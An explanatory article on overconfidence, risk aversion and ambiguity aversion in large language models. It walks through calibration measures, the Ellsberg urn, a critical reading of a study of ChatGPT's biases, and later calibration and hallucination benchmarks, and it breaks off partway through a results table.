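# Overconfidence and ambiguity avoidance in large language models

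## What do overconfidence, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion mean?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them to judge how likely a forecast is to come true, which of two investments to make, or whether to go ahead with a plan when nobody knows the odds. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people handle such questions, and have named three common tendencies. Overconfidence means rating one's own answers as more accurate than they are. Risk aversion means preferring a certain payoff to a gamble that is worth more on average. Ambiguity aversion means preferring known odds to unknown odds when nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse. Researchers have looked for all three in language models, often with tests borrowed from experiments on people.

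### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of instructions carried out well. They also use reinforcement learning, in which people or other programs rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The models in wide use at the time of *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) had already gone through such training. According to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's predictions towards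 the behaviour that earned the most reward. A habit such as caution could therefore come from the human-written text or from the later ratings.

Some chatbots are also reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

At each step of a chatbot's reply, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. With a setting called temperature at 1.0, the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at lower settings it favours the most likely tokens more strongly. A chatbot asked the same question fifty times may therefore give one answer thirty-five times and a different answer fifteen times.

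For this reason, experimenters repeat their questions. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave a model each choice 50 times at temperature 1.0 and recorded how often it took each option. When researchers report that a model "prefers" an option, they are describing how often it chose that option, without claiming anything about whether it has wants.

### Confidence and accuracy

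Stated confidence is the probability, usually between 0 and 100%, that a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates this figure as text, just as it generates the answer, and the figure may not match the probabilities the model computes internally for its tokens. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence because commercial developers often don't give outsiders access to those internal probabilities. It cautions that a stated figure may partly reflect how the prompt is framed.

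Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and states 80% confidence in each answer. If it is well calibrated, about eight answers should be right. If only six are right, its overconfidence is its average confidence of 80% minus its accuracy of 60%, or 20 percentage points. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap, and a negative gap means underconfidence. Ten questions are far too few to judge a real model, since a perfectly calibrated one would get six or fewer right about one time in eight by chance.

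A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A chatbot that gets three answers in ten right and is 30% confident in each is perfectly calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a chatbot is 90% confident in five answers and 30% confident in five others, and gets three right in each group. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the gap is zero, but it is overconfident on the first five and underconfident on the other five.

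The Brier score catches such cases, because it squares the error on each question before averaging. For every answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. In the example with 80% confidence and six right answers:

- each right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- each wrong answer contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64;
- the total is 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.80, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.28.

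A lower score is better. If the chatbot had put 60% on each of the same ten answers, its score would have been 0.24. In general, if an answer has a true chance q of being right and the chatbot reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) is uncertainty that only more knowledge can remove. ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score as their main measure because a model optimizing only for its score does best by reporting its true belief.

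Random guessing gives the test a useful baseline. On a question with four options, someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A model with a higher score would do better on this measure by doing the same.

A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". Abstention complicates error counts, because a model that often abstains will make few mistakes. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, accounts for this with a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10 has a hallucination rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%. A second model that gets only 30 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 60 has a rate of 10 out of 70, or 14%.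 The second model answers half as many questions correctly, but it is far less likely to guess when it lacks the answer.

### Sure options and gambles

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. One gamble that Mikaelson and colleagues used pays 20 tokens with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise. (These tokens are points in a game, not the pieces of words described above.) Its expected value is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. The alternative to the gamble is a sure option, which pays a fixed number of tokens with certainty.

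A chooser's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount at which it is indifferent between taking that amount and gambling. A chooser would presumably gamble if the sure amount were 1 token and take the sure amount if it were 19, so its certainty equivalent lies somewhere in between. Mikaelson and colleagues find it by offering the model sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, counting how often it takes each one, and fitting a smooth curve to the shares. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

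For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the crossing came at 7.57 tokens. A chooser that switches there will accept 8 tokens in place of a gamble that pays 10 on average. The risk premium expresses this as a share of the expected value:

(7.57 − 10) / 10 = −0.243, or about −24%.

A chooser with a negative premium is risk averse, since it would accept a sure amount below the expected value instead of the gamble. A chooser with a premium of zero is risk neutral, and one with a positive premium is risk seeking, since it would give up the gamble only for a sure amount above the expected value. The sign convention differs between studies. In *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion*, Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026) follow the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt and subtract the certainty equivalent from the expected value, which gives the same chooser a premium of +24%.

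The sure amounts were whole tokens, which also affects the result slightly. A model that gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure option at 10 has a fitted switching point of about 9.5, and Mikaelson and colleagues treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. Relative to 9.49, the shortfall at 7.57 is closer to 20%.

People show the same tendency. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave students and university faculty hypothetical choices. In one, 95 respondents chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about the median family's net monthly income at the time, and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble has an expected value of 3,200, yet 80% of the respondents took the sure 3,000. A single choice like this only sets a limit on the risk premium, which is below −6% for anyone who prefers the sure 3,000. A Zurich experiment from 2003, whose data *Comparing the Empirical Content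 of Economic Theories* (2026) uses as an example, measured certainty equivalents directly. On average, 179 people valued a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs at 15.16 francs, against an expected value of 19.00, which is a premium of about −20%. Individual answers ranged from 1 franc to 20.

Economists traditionally explain risk aversion by assuming that each extra unit of money adds less satisfaction, or utility, than the one before. The certainty equivalent is then the sure amount whose utility equals the average utility of the gamble. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the 20-token gamble has an average utility of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24. That is the square root of 5, so the certainty equivalent is 5 tokens and the premium is −50%. A switching point of 7.57 would correspond to a utility function that curves less.

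The explanation is hard to apply to tokens that cannot buy anything, and Mikaelson and colleagues do not claim that it applies. They point out that someone may turn down a gamble because she wants a sure thing or because she has little use for a larger sum, and their method does not separate these motives.

Kahneman and Tversky found that the utility curve does not fully account for people's choices either. In a second problem, they cut both chances of winning to a quarter, so respondents chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. This time 65% chose the larger prize. If u is utility and the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the sure 3,000 in the original problem requires u(3,000) to be greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), while preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 requires it to be smaller. No utility curve can meet both conditions. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people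 give extra weight to certainty, which they called the certainty effect.

The effect reverses when people face losses. Given a choice between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% of respondents chose the gamble, although it loses 200 more on average. Calling a person or a model risk averse is therefore imprecise without naming the kind of choice. Context may also matter, so experimenters often replace the bare gamble with a vignette, a short description of a situation in which the chooser has to decide. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote vignettes on subjects including investment portfolios and agricultural policy.

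### Unknown odds

The chooser knows the probabilities in all of these gambles, but not in many other decisions. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (Sozzo, 2019) uses the word "risk" only for situations in which the probabilities are known, or can be calculated or estimated from past data, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities are not known, such as how a new president will perform.

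Both examples come from the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which also contains the standard test for ambiguity aversion. In the test, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you may bet on its colour.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
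|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black. Then you choose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. Ellsberg reports that people very often pick red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. Each time they have picked the bet whose odds they know. Taken alone, either choice is easy to justify. Together they fit no assignment of probabilities at all, as a few lines of algebra show:

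1. Let r, b and y be the probabilities that the chooser assigns to red, black and yellow.
2. Preferring red to black means that r > b.
3. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that b + y > r + y.
4. Subtracting y from both sides of line 3 leaves b > r, which contradicts line 2.

Ellsberg gives the same proof in a footnote, with two of the colour labels swapped. The argument does not use the fact that a third of the balls are red, so it rules out every set of probabilities, including mistaken ones. It also does not depend on how much the chooser values $100. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who likes money and thinks in probabilities should take the bet with the better chance of winning, and risk aversion cannot explain the pattern.

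The choices also break the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage had proposed as part of a definition of rational choice. A yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each pair (nothing in the first pair, $100 in the second), so its payoff should not affect which bet is better. Some of Ellsberg's respondents changed their answers once they saw the conflict, but others, including Savage, decided on reflection to keep their choices.

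The test needs two choices because one choice can't separate a dislike of unknown odds from a pessimistic guess about them. Someone who picks red over black may just suspect that the urn holds few black balls. But that person should then expect many yellow balls and go on to bet on red or yellow. The same caution applies to any chatbot test that consists of one question about a familiar and an unfamiliar option.

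Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and gave no percentages. Later researchers ran proper experiments, often with a simpler version that he also described. In this version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Of 200 people to whom Sozzo and others gave this test, 158 chose the urn with known contents both when betting on red and when betting on black. Another 26 chose the unknown urn both times, and 16 switched between urns. Participants could not say they were indifferent, so some of the 158 may have chosen the known urn only to break a tie.

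A small change to the urn removes that doubt. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, let people bet on white from an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow from an urn with 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Nobody who thinks in probabilities should bet on white. It wins 49% of the time, while either green or yellow must have a chance of at least 50%, because their chances add up to 100%. People who bet on white are therefore willing to accept at least a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for known odds. Kuzmics and colleagues also cite a survey of 39 earlier experiments, in which slightly more than half of the participants on average counted as ambiguity averse.

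Ambiguity aversion can also reverse. Sozzo gives the example of a patient whose doctor estimates the probability of serious disease, while other doctors disagree, some putting it much higher and some much lower. If the single estimate is low, the patient may prefer it to the disputed range, for fear that the truth is worse. If it is high, the patient may prefer the ambiguity, because the disagreement offers hope.

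### How the three ideas differ

Overconfidence is an error about one's own accuracy. Anyone with the right answers can detect it by comparing average confidence with the share of correct answers. Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are attitudes to uncertainty in the world. People disagree about whether either attitude is a mistake, and there is no answer key for checking whether a price such as 7.57 tokens for a gamble is wrong.

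The tests separate these ideas by controlling what information the chooser has. In the 20-token gamble, the experimenter states the odds, so the chooser has no estimate of its own to be overconfident about. With everyday questions, the chooser has to estimate its own chance of being right. Suppose a quiz awards one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Answering has a positive expected value whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a model estimates its chance at 70% when it is really 40%, its expected gain from answering appears to be 0.4 points, but it will lose 0.2 on average. Overconfidence pushes a model towards answering too often and risk aversion pushes it towards abstaining too often, so someone who only counted abstentions could not tell how much of each was present.

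A person or model can be overconfident, risk averse and ambiguity averse at the same time, and so give cautious advice while being too sure that it is right. For example, a chatbot might assign a 90% probability to investment forecasts that come true 60% of the time, recommend a guaranteed return of 3% over a fund with an expected return of 5%, and steer a client away from a new market because there is no data for estimating the odds there.

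## What did the study that found all three tendencies in ChatGPT show?

In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that psychologists and economists have documented in people. The claim that ChatGPT is overconfident, risk averse and ambiguity averse comes from their study. They posted a first version in March 2023 and published the final one in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* in 2025.

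The main experiment used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023, which have long been superseded. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 version, and a user's table in an OpenAI forum thread, *Deprecation notice*, gives September 2024 for the GPT-3.5 version. OpenAI plans to retire even the original GPT-5, from August 2025, on 11 December 2026. Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the same models, and its results are a poor guide to current ones. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the 2026 models they tested were close to risk neutral.

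### Eighteen biases and three framings

For each bias, Chen and colleagues took a question that earlier researchers had put to people and changed its wording as little as possible. They called this version the standard framing. They then wrote two business versions of the same problem, one about inventory or purchasing and the other about another area of operations management, such as hospital staffing or factory capacity.

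The researchers sent every prompt to each model 30 times at a temperature of 1.0, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Kirshner, in *Managers versus ChatGPT*, puts the total at nearly 8,000 responses. In a smaller first round in early 2023, the researchers held ten conversations per experiment with the version of ChatGPT then on OpenAI's website.

The researchers mostly used p-values to decide whether a model had a preference. A p-value is the probability of seeing a split at least as uneven as the actual one if the model were choosing at random. They generally treated values below 0.01 as significant and values between 0.01 and 0.05 as borderline. A low value shows that a model answers one particular prompt consistently, but not that it would answer a different lottery or staffing problem the same way. The study has only three wordings per bias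 to test that.

### Confidence in wrong answers

To test overconfidence, Chen and colleagues needed questions with right answers. General knowledge questions were too easy. When they asked the early ChatGPT whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, it was right all ten times, with 100% confidence each time, so there was no error to detect. They instead used five kinds of reasoning task from elsewhere in the study, and after each answer they asked, "How confident are you about your previous answer (0%-100%)?"

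The best known of the five is the Linda problem. The prompt describes Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks the model to rank eight statements about her by likelihood. One is that she is a bank teller, and another is that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely than the first, because everyone who fits it is also a bank teller. The early ChatGPT still ranked the second higher in all ten conversations. In the original experiment, 85% of people made the same mistake.

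In the card task, the model is given four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, and has to pick the ones that test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The other tasks were a calculation about a medical test, a count of the ways a bus can make a given number of stops, and three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The early ChatGPT's results are below.

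| Task | Correct answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linda problem | 0% | 91.65% |
| Four cards | 0% | 100% |
| Linda problem, reworded to compare head counts | 20% | 100% |
| Three short puzzles | 66.67% | 99.98% |
| Medical test for a rare disease | 70% | 99.88% |
| Bus stops | 90% | 100% |
| Meaning of "absinthe" | 100% | 100% |

If each row counts equally, average confidence was about 99% and accuracy about 50%, so ChatGPT was overconfident by 49 percentage points. Its stated confidence also did not help identify wrong answers, since it was 100% both for the card task, which ChatGPT always got wrong, and for absinthe, which it always got right.

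Chen and colleagues describe the June 2023 models more mildly, writing that GPT "seems to often over-estimate its rate of success". GPT-4's overconfidence must have come mainly from the Linda and card tasks, where it did badly in all three framings. It could not have been overconfident on the medical-test questions or the three short puzzles in their standard wording, because it answered all of them correctly.

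The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The Linda and card problems became famous because they mislead people, and none of the 18 participants in the original card experiment picked the right pair. A quiz made up of questions like the one about absinthe would have produced a gap close to zero. Asking each question ten times does not solve this problem, since ten wrong answers about Linda are still evidence about one question. In the abstract of their working paper, Chen and colleagues call ChatGPT "highly overconfident". The results support that for a handful of well-known trick questions, but they don't show how overconfident it was on the questions people normally ask.

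### Safer and riskier options

In the main test of risk aversion, ChatGPT was asked which of two lotteries is better. The safer one paid $5.50 or $4.50 with equal probability, and the riskier one paid $9 or $1 with equal probability, so both had an expected value of $5. In a second version, the riskier lottery's top prize was $9.50, which raised its expected value to $5.25. A risk-neutral chooser should be indifferent in the first version and take the riskier lottery in the second.

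GPT-4 mostly took the safer lottery in both versions. Chen and colleagues report that its rate of choosing the riskier lottery was lower than GPT-3.5's by 84% in the first version and 93% in the second. In the second version, GPT-4 can have chosen the riskier, better-paying lottery in at most about 7% of its replies, or two out of thirty, whether the 93% is a relative fall or percentage points. It also preferred the safer option in the inventory framing, where a manager chooses between a smaller and a larger order of widgets, with profits a thousand times the lottery prizes.

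Such a result shows that GPT-4 was risk averse, but not how risk averse. The safer lottery was close to a sure $5, so preferring it implies a risk premium below (5 − 5.25) / 5.25, or about −5%. The average participant in the Zurich experiment, whose premium was around −20%, would have made the same choice.

GPT-3.5 behaved differently, favouring the riskier lottery in the standard framing when that lottery paid more. The early ChatGPT did the same, choosing it nine times out of ten and explaining that $5.25 is more than $5. GPT-3.5's results in the inventory framing are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues make two claims about them that can hardly both be true. They describe its risk-taking as high, but also report no clear difference from GPT-4, which avoided risk.

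The third framing contains a more serious problem. It casts the model as an emergency-room manager choosing how many nurses to schedule for a weekend. Scheduling fewer is the riskier plan, because a busy weekend would mean calling in expensive agency staff. These are the figures in the version that Chen and colleagues label as giving the riskier option a higher expected value:

| Plan | Cost if arrivals are high | Cost if arrivals are low | Average cost |
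|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer nurses (riskier) | $9,500 | $1,000 | $5,250 |
| More nurses (safer) | $5,500 | $4,500 | $5,000 |

The expected values here are costs, and the riskier plan's is $250 higher. That plan is also less predictable, so a risk-neutral manager and a risk-averse one should both reject it. Choosing the safe plan is correct and is not evidence of excessive caution.

GPT-4 did not choose the safer plan consistently. When both plans cost $5,000 on average, the p-value for its preference was 0.0428, which matches 21 safe choices out of 30. When the riskier plan became more expensive, the p-value was 0.201, which matches 19 out of 30, so GPT-4 seems to have picked the worse plan in about a third of its replies. GPT-3.5 chose the riskier plan less often once its cost had gone up, with a borderline p-value of 0.045. Given the costs, this was a change in the right direction, although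 Chen and colleagues count it as a decrease in risk-taking where a rational chooser would take more risk.

They also tested both models on Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. GPT-4 strongly preferred the sure amount in the standard framing and in the inventory framing, where the sure amount came from staying with a reliable supplier. GPT-3.5 had no clear preference in either. But in the operations framing, which presented the gamble as an investment in factory capacity, both models strongly preferred the gamble. Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be* quotes the paper's statement that "GPT-4 shows a stronger preference for certainty than even humans do", but that does not hold for the capacity investment.

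When the choices involved losses instead of gains, both models chose a sure loss of $3,000 over an 80% chance of losing $4,000 in every framing, while most people choose the gamble. Here the models' preference for certainty led them to the better answer, because the gamble loses $3,200 on average.

The order of the options could have affected some of these results. The safer lottery always came first in the standard and inventory prompts, and the sample code that Chen and colleagues published does not shuffle the options. But order cannot explain all of the results, because GPT-4 chose the sure $3,000 in two framings even though it was listed second.

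### Known and unknown odds

To test for ambiguity aversion, Chen and colleagues used Ellsberg's urn and added a sentence stressing that the black and yellow balls total 60. An ambiguity-averse model would favour red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second.

GPT-4 clearly leaned towards the options with known odds. It did so again in the operations framing, where an electronics manufacturer has to prepare for one of three possible regulations. Energy-efficiency rules have a one-third chance of becoming law, while waste rules and data-security rules share the remaining two-thirds in an unknown split.

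The inventory framing reversed the result. In it, an importer has to guess which fruit will become popular next season. Mangosteen has a one-third chance, and durian and rambutan share the other two-thirds. GPT-4's replies shifted towards the options with unknown odds, which were durian when the choice was between single fruits and mangosteen with rambutan when it was between pairs. The shift was about as strong as in the other two framings.

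A belief that durian sells well or earns more per crate would not explain the reversal, because rambutan is in both pairs. Anyone who prefers durian to mangosteen for such a reason should also prefer the pair that contains durian. GPT-4 may have treated the second question as asking which fruits sell well together. The prompt's confusing wording may also have contributed, since it says that the importer can afford two types of fruit, mangosteen and durian, and then asks which one to buy. In either case, GPT-4 switched from ambiguity aversion to ambiguity seeking when only the story changed.

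GPT-3.5 barely showed ambiguity aversion, with a p-value of 0.038 in the operations framing and no sign of the effect in the other two. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model often failing to understand that the black and yellow balls add up to 60. The early ChatGPT had similar trouble. In eight out of ten conversations, it preferred betting on red or yellow to betting on black or yellow, and it typically explained this by counting all 60 non-red balls as yellow, which would make the bet certain to pay $100. A model has to understand the urn before its answers can reveal an attitude to ambiguity, and Chen and colleagues note that the bias appeared in the more capable model.

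### How the results became general claims

Most people met the study through a press release, INFORMS's *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025). INFORMS is the professional association that publishes the journal. Its release lists four habits of ChatGPT, among them "Play it safe" and "Avoid ambiguity", and attributes them to "AI" in general. GPT-4's results in the three framings were more mixed:

| Choice offered to GPT-4 | Standard | Inventory | Operations |
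|---|---|---|---|
| Safer or riskier option, with the riskier one averaging 5% higher | Safer | Safer | No clear preference (the amounts were costs) |
| Sure $3,000 or 80% chance of $4,000 | Sure amount | Sure amount | Gamble |
| Sure loss of $3,000 or 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Sure loss | Sure loss | Sure loss |
| Known or unknown odds | Known | Unknown | Known |

"Play it safe" fairly describes most of the table, although in the third row the safe choice was also the better one. It does not describe GPT-3.5, which Kirshner says was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. "Avoid ambiguity" has less support. Of the six combinations of model and framing, two showed clear ambiguity aversion, one was borderline, two showed none, and one showed the reverse.

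The published abstract of *A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar* is worded more carefully. It reports that the models mirrored human biases in almost half of the experiments, and that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on mathematical problems but more biased on questions of preference. It also describes the answers as notably consistent across framings. That may be true of the 18 biases taken together, but GPT-4's attitudes to gambles and to unknown odds both changed with the setting. *AI biases work* (2024), another set of workplace experiments, covered 40,000 conversations with popular models and also found biases that were sometimes the opposite of human ones.

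ChatGPT largely avoided some common human errors, such as base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence about it. In the medical-test question, a disease affects one person in 1,000, the test for it has a 5% false positive rate, and the task is to estimate how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. The answer is about 2%, and GPT-4 got it right every time. In the original study of this question, only 11 of 60 respondents at Harvard Medical School did, and the average estimate was 56%.

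The models also mostly avoided the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with a failing project because of the money already spent on it. Both usually advised against finishing the development of an aircraft after a competitor had launched a better one, whether or not the project was already 90% complete. Live Science correctly reports that ChatGPT avoided both base-rate neglect and the sunk-cost fallacy, although the article's subheading lists them among AI's common failings.

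GPT-4's perfect score on base rates may be partly due to recognising a famous problem and giving its usual solution. The inventory version of the question, about returned smartphones, contains a wording error. It literally states that 5% of returned phones are undamaged, which would make the chance that a returned phone is defective 95%. Chen and colleagues still scored 2% as the right answer, and GPT-4 gave it every time.

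The same worry applies to the biases the study did find, because many papers and textbooks include the standard questions along with the answers people typically give. Live Science reports that Chen and colleagues took the stability of ChatGPT's responses across framings as evidence that it was not repeating memorised examples. However, the business versions often kept the original numbers, such as the 80% chance of $4,000.

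Some evidence suggests that models pick up biases from descriptions of them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen 2.5, the abstracts of three research reviews on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion described in the review, the more of it the models showed in their choices about coin-toss bets, even though the reviews presented it as a bias. The prompts told the models to use only the information provided, so part of the effect may come from following that instruction. Text in a prompt may also affect models differently from text in their training data.

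### The advice to managers

INFORMS reports that the study's authors recommend regular audits of decisions made with AI. Co-author Meena Andiappan compares AI to "an employee who makes important decisions" and says it therefore needs oversight and ethical guidelines. Co-author Tracy Jenkin advises managers to test different models on their own decisions and keep retesting them. Lead author Yang Chen told Live Science that GPT is best used where people would already trust a calculator.

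Jenkin's advice fits the results best. In the same study, GPT-3.5 preferred the riskier lottery while GPT-4 preferred the safer one, and GPT-4's response to unknown odds reversed when the question was about fruit instead of regulations. A fixed correction for caution would therefore do harm in some cases. For example, a hospital manager who had read that ChatGPT avoids risk and adjusted its staffing advice towards more risk would have moved towards the plan that costs $250 more on average.

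## Do current chatbots overrate the accuracy of their answers?

Many current chatbots still overrate the accuracy of their answers, but the size of the error varies widely between models and kinds of question. The 49-point gap that Chen and colleagues found in the early ChatGPT came from a handful of famous puzzles. Later researchers have used hundreds or thousands of new questions, and on one of these tests the best-calibrated model slightly underrated its accuracy. Large errors remain in some models, on very hard factual questions, and when models predict whether they will complete a programming task.

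### Stated confidence on 200 new questions

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, contains 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote them all by hand and keeps them private, so that developers cannot train models on them. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
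- Mathematics, with calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

For each question, the model had to choose one of four options and state the probability that its choice was right. According to the prompt, 25 meant a random guess. Fifteen models answered every question three times, and one human volunteer answered each once.

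The table gives results for the volunteer and nine of the models. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the absolute gaps. The last column gives the Brier score that the volunteer and each model would have received if their stated confidence in every answer had equalled their overall accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.6, that is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182.

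| | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Brier score | Brier score if confidence never varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 6.7 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 11.0 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
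| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 18.8 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On average, its stated confidence was at most about 7 points below its accuracy, because that gap cannot exceed the calibration error. Its stated probabilities covered the whole range, and its answers were right more often when the probability was higher. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they were only weakly related to whether the answer was right. It was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions.

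The last five models in the table did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and reporting 25%. Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that. One that is right 58% of the time and reports 58% for every answer scores 0.244. The last column is therefore a fairer standard. It shows that Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave somewhat useful confidence figures. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, miscalibration cancelled out whatever information the figures carried. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have done by reporting its overall accuracy for every answer.

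On the unknowable questions, models with good overall scores usually reported 25% confidence, as they should, but they were right far more than a quarter of the time. That should not happen if the answers really were unknowable, so the wrong options probably contained clues. Part of the underconfidence that ffrench-Constant and colleagues report here may therefore come from how they wrote the questions. The human volunteer got 14 of the 50 right, close to the 12 or 13 expected from guessing.

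Anthropic's models improved with each release. The Brier score of its larger Opus models fell from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions, and that of the smaller Sonnet models from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145. Google's newest small model did worse than its older ones. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

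The difference of 0.002 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the human score is too small to show that the model is better calibrated than people. It is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model, and the human score comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The test also has few questions, all in English and all multiple choice. By late 2026, newer models had overtaken all fifteen models tested.

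### Guessing instead of abstaining

A chatbot can also show overconfidence by answering when it should say it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with factual questions that have short, exact answers. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search engine or other tools. The researchers instructed them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

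A second model then graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asked for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader counted "25" as partially correct and "28.0 million" as incorrect.

Because the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not get fully right, it can be high even for a model that is rarely wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, has Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. From those two figures:

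- 79 answers are right;
- 79 − 67 = 12 are wrong;
- the other 9 questions are partially right or unanswered;
- the hallucination rate is 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%.

When Claude Fable 5.2 lacks the full answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. But the model lacks the full answer to only 21 questions in 100.

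At the other extreme, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. Whatever their accuracy, they give at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, because the rate applies to only part of the questions. That is a third of the number Claude Fable 5.2 gives.

The same arithmetic applies to older results. The three older models in this table took the original test, which was easier because version 1.1 dropped questions that most models could answer.

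| | Right per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong share of all right or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 79 | about 57% | 12 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67 | 73% | 24 | 26% |
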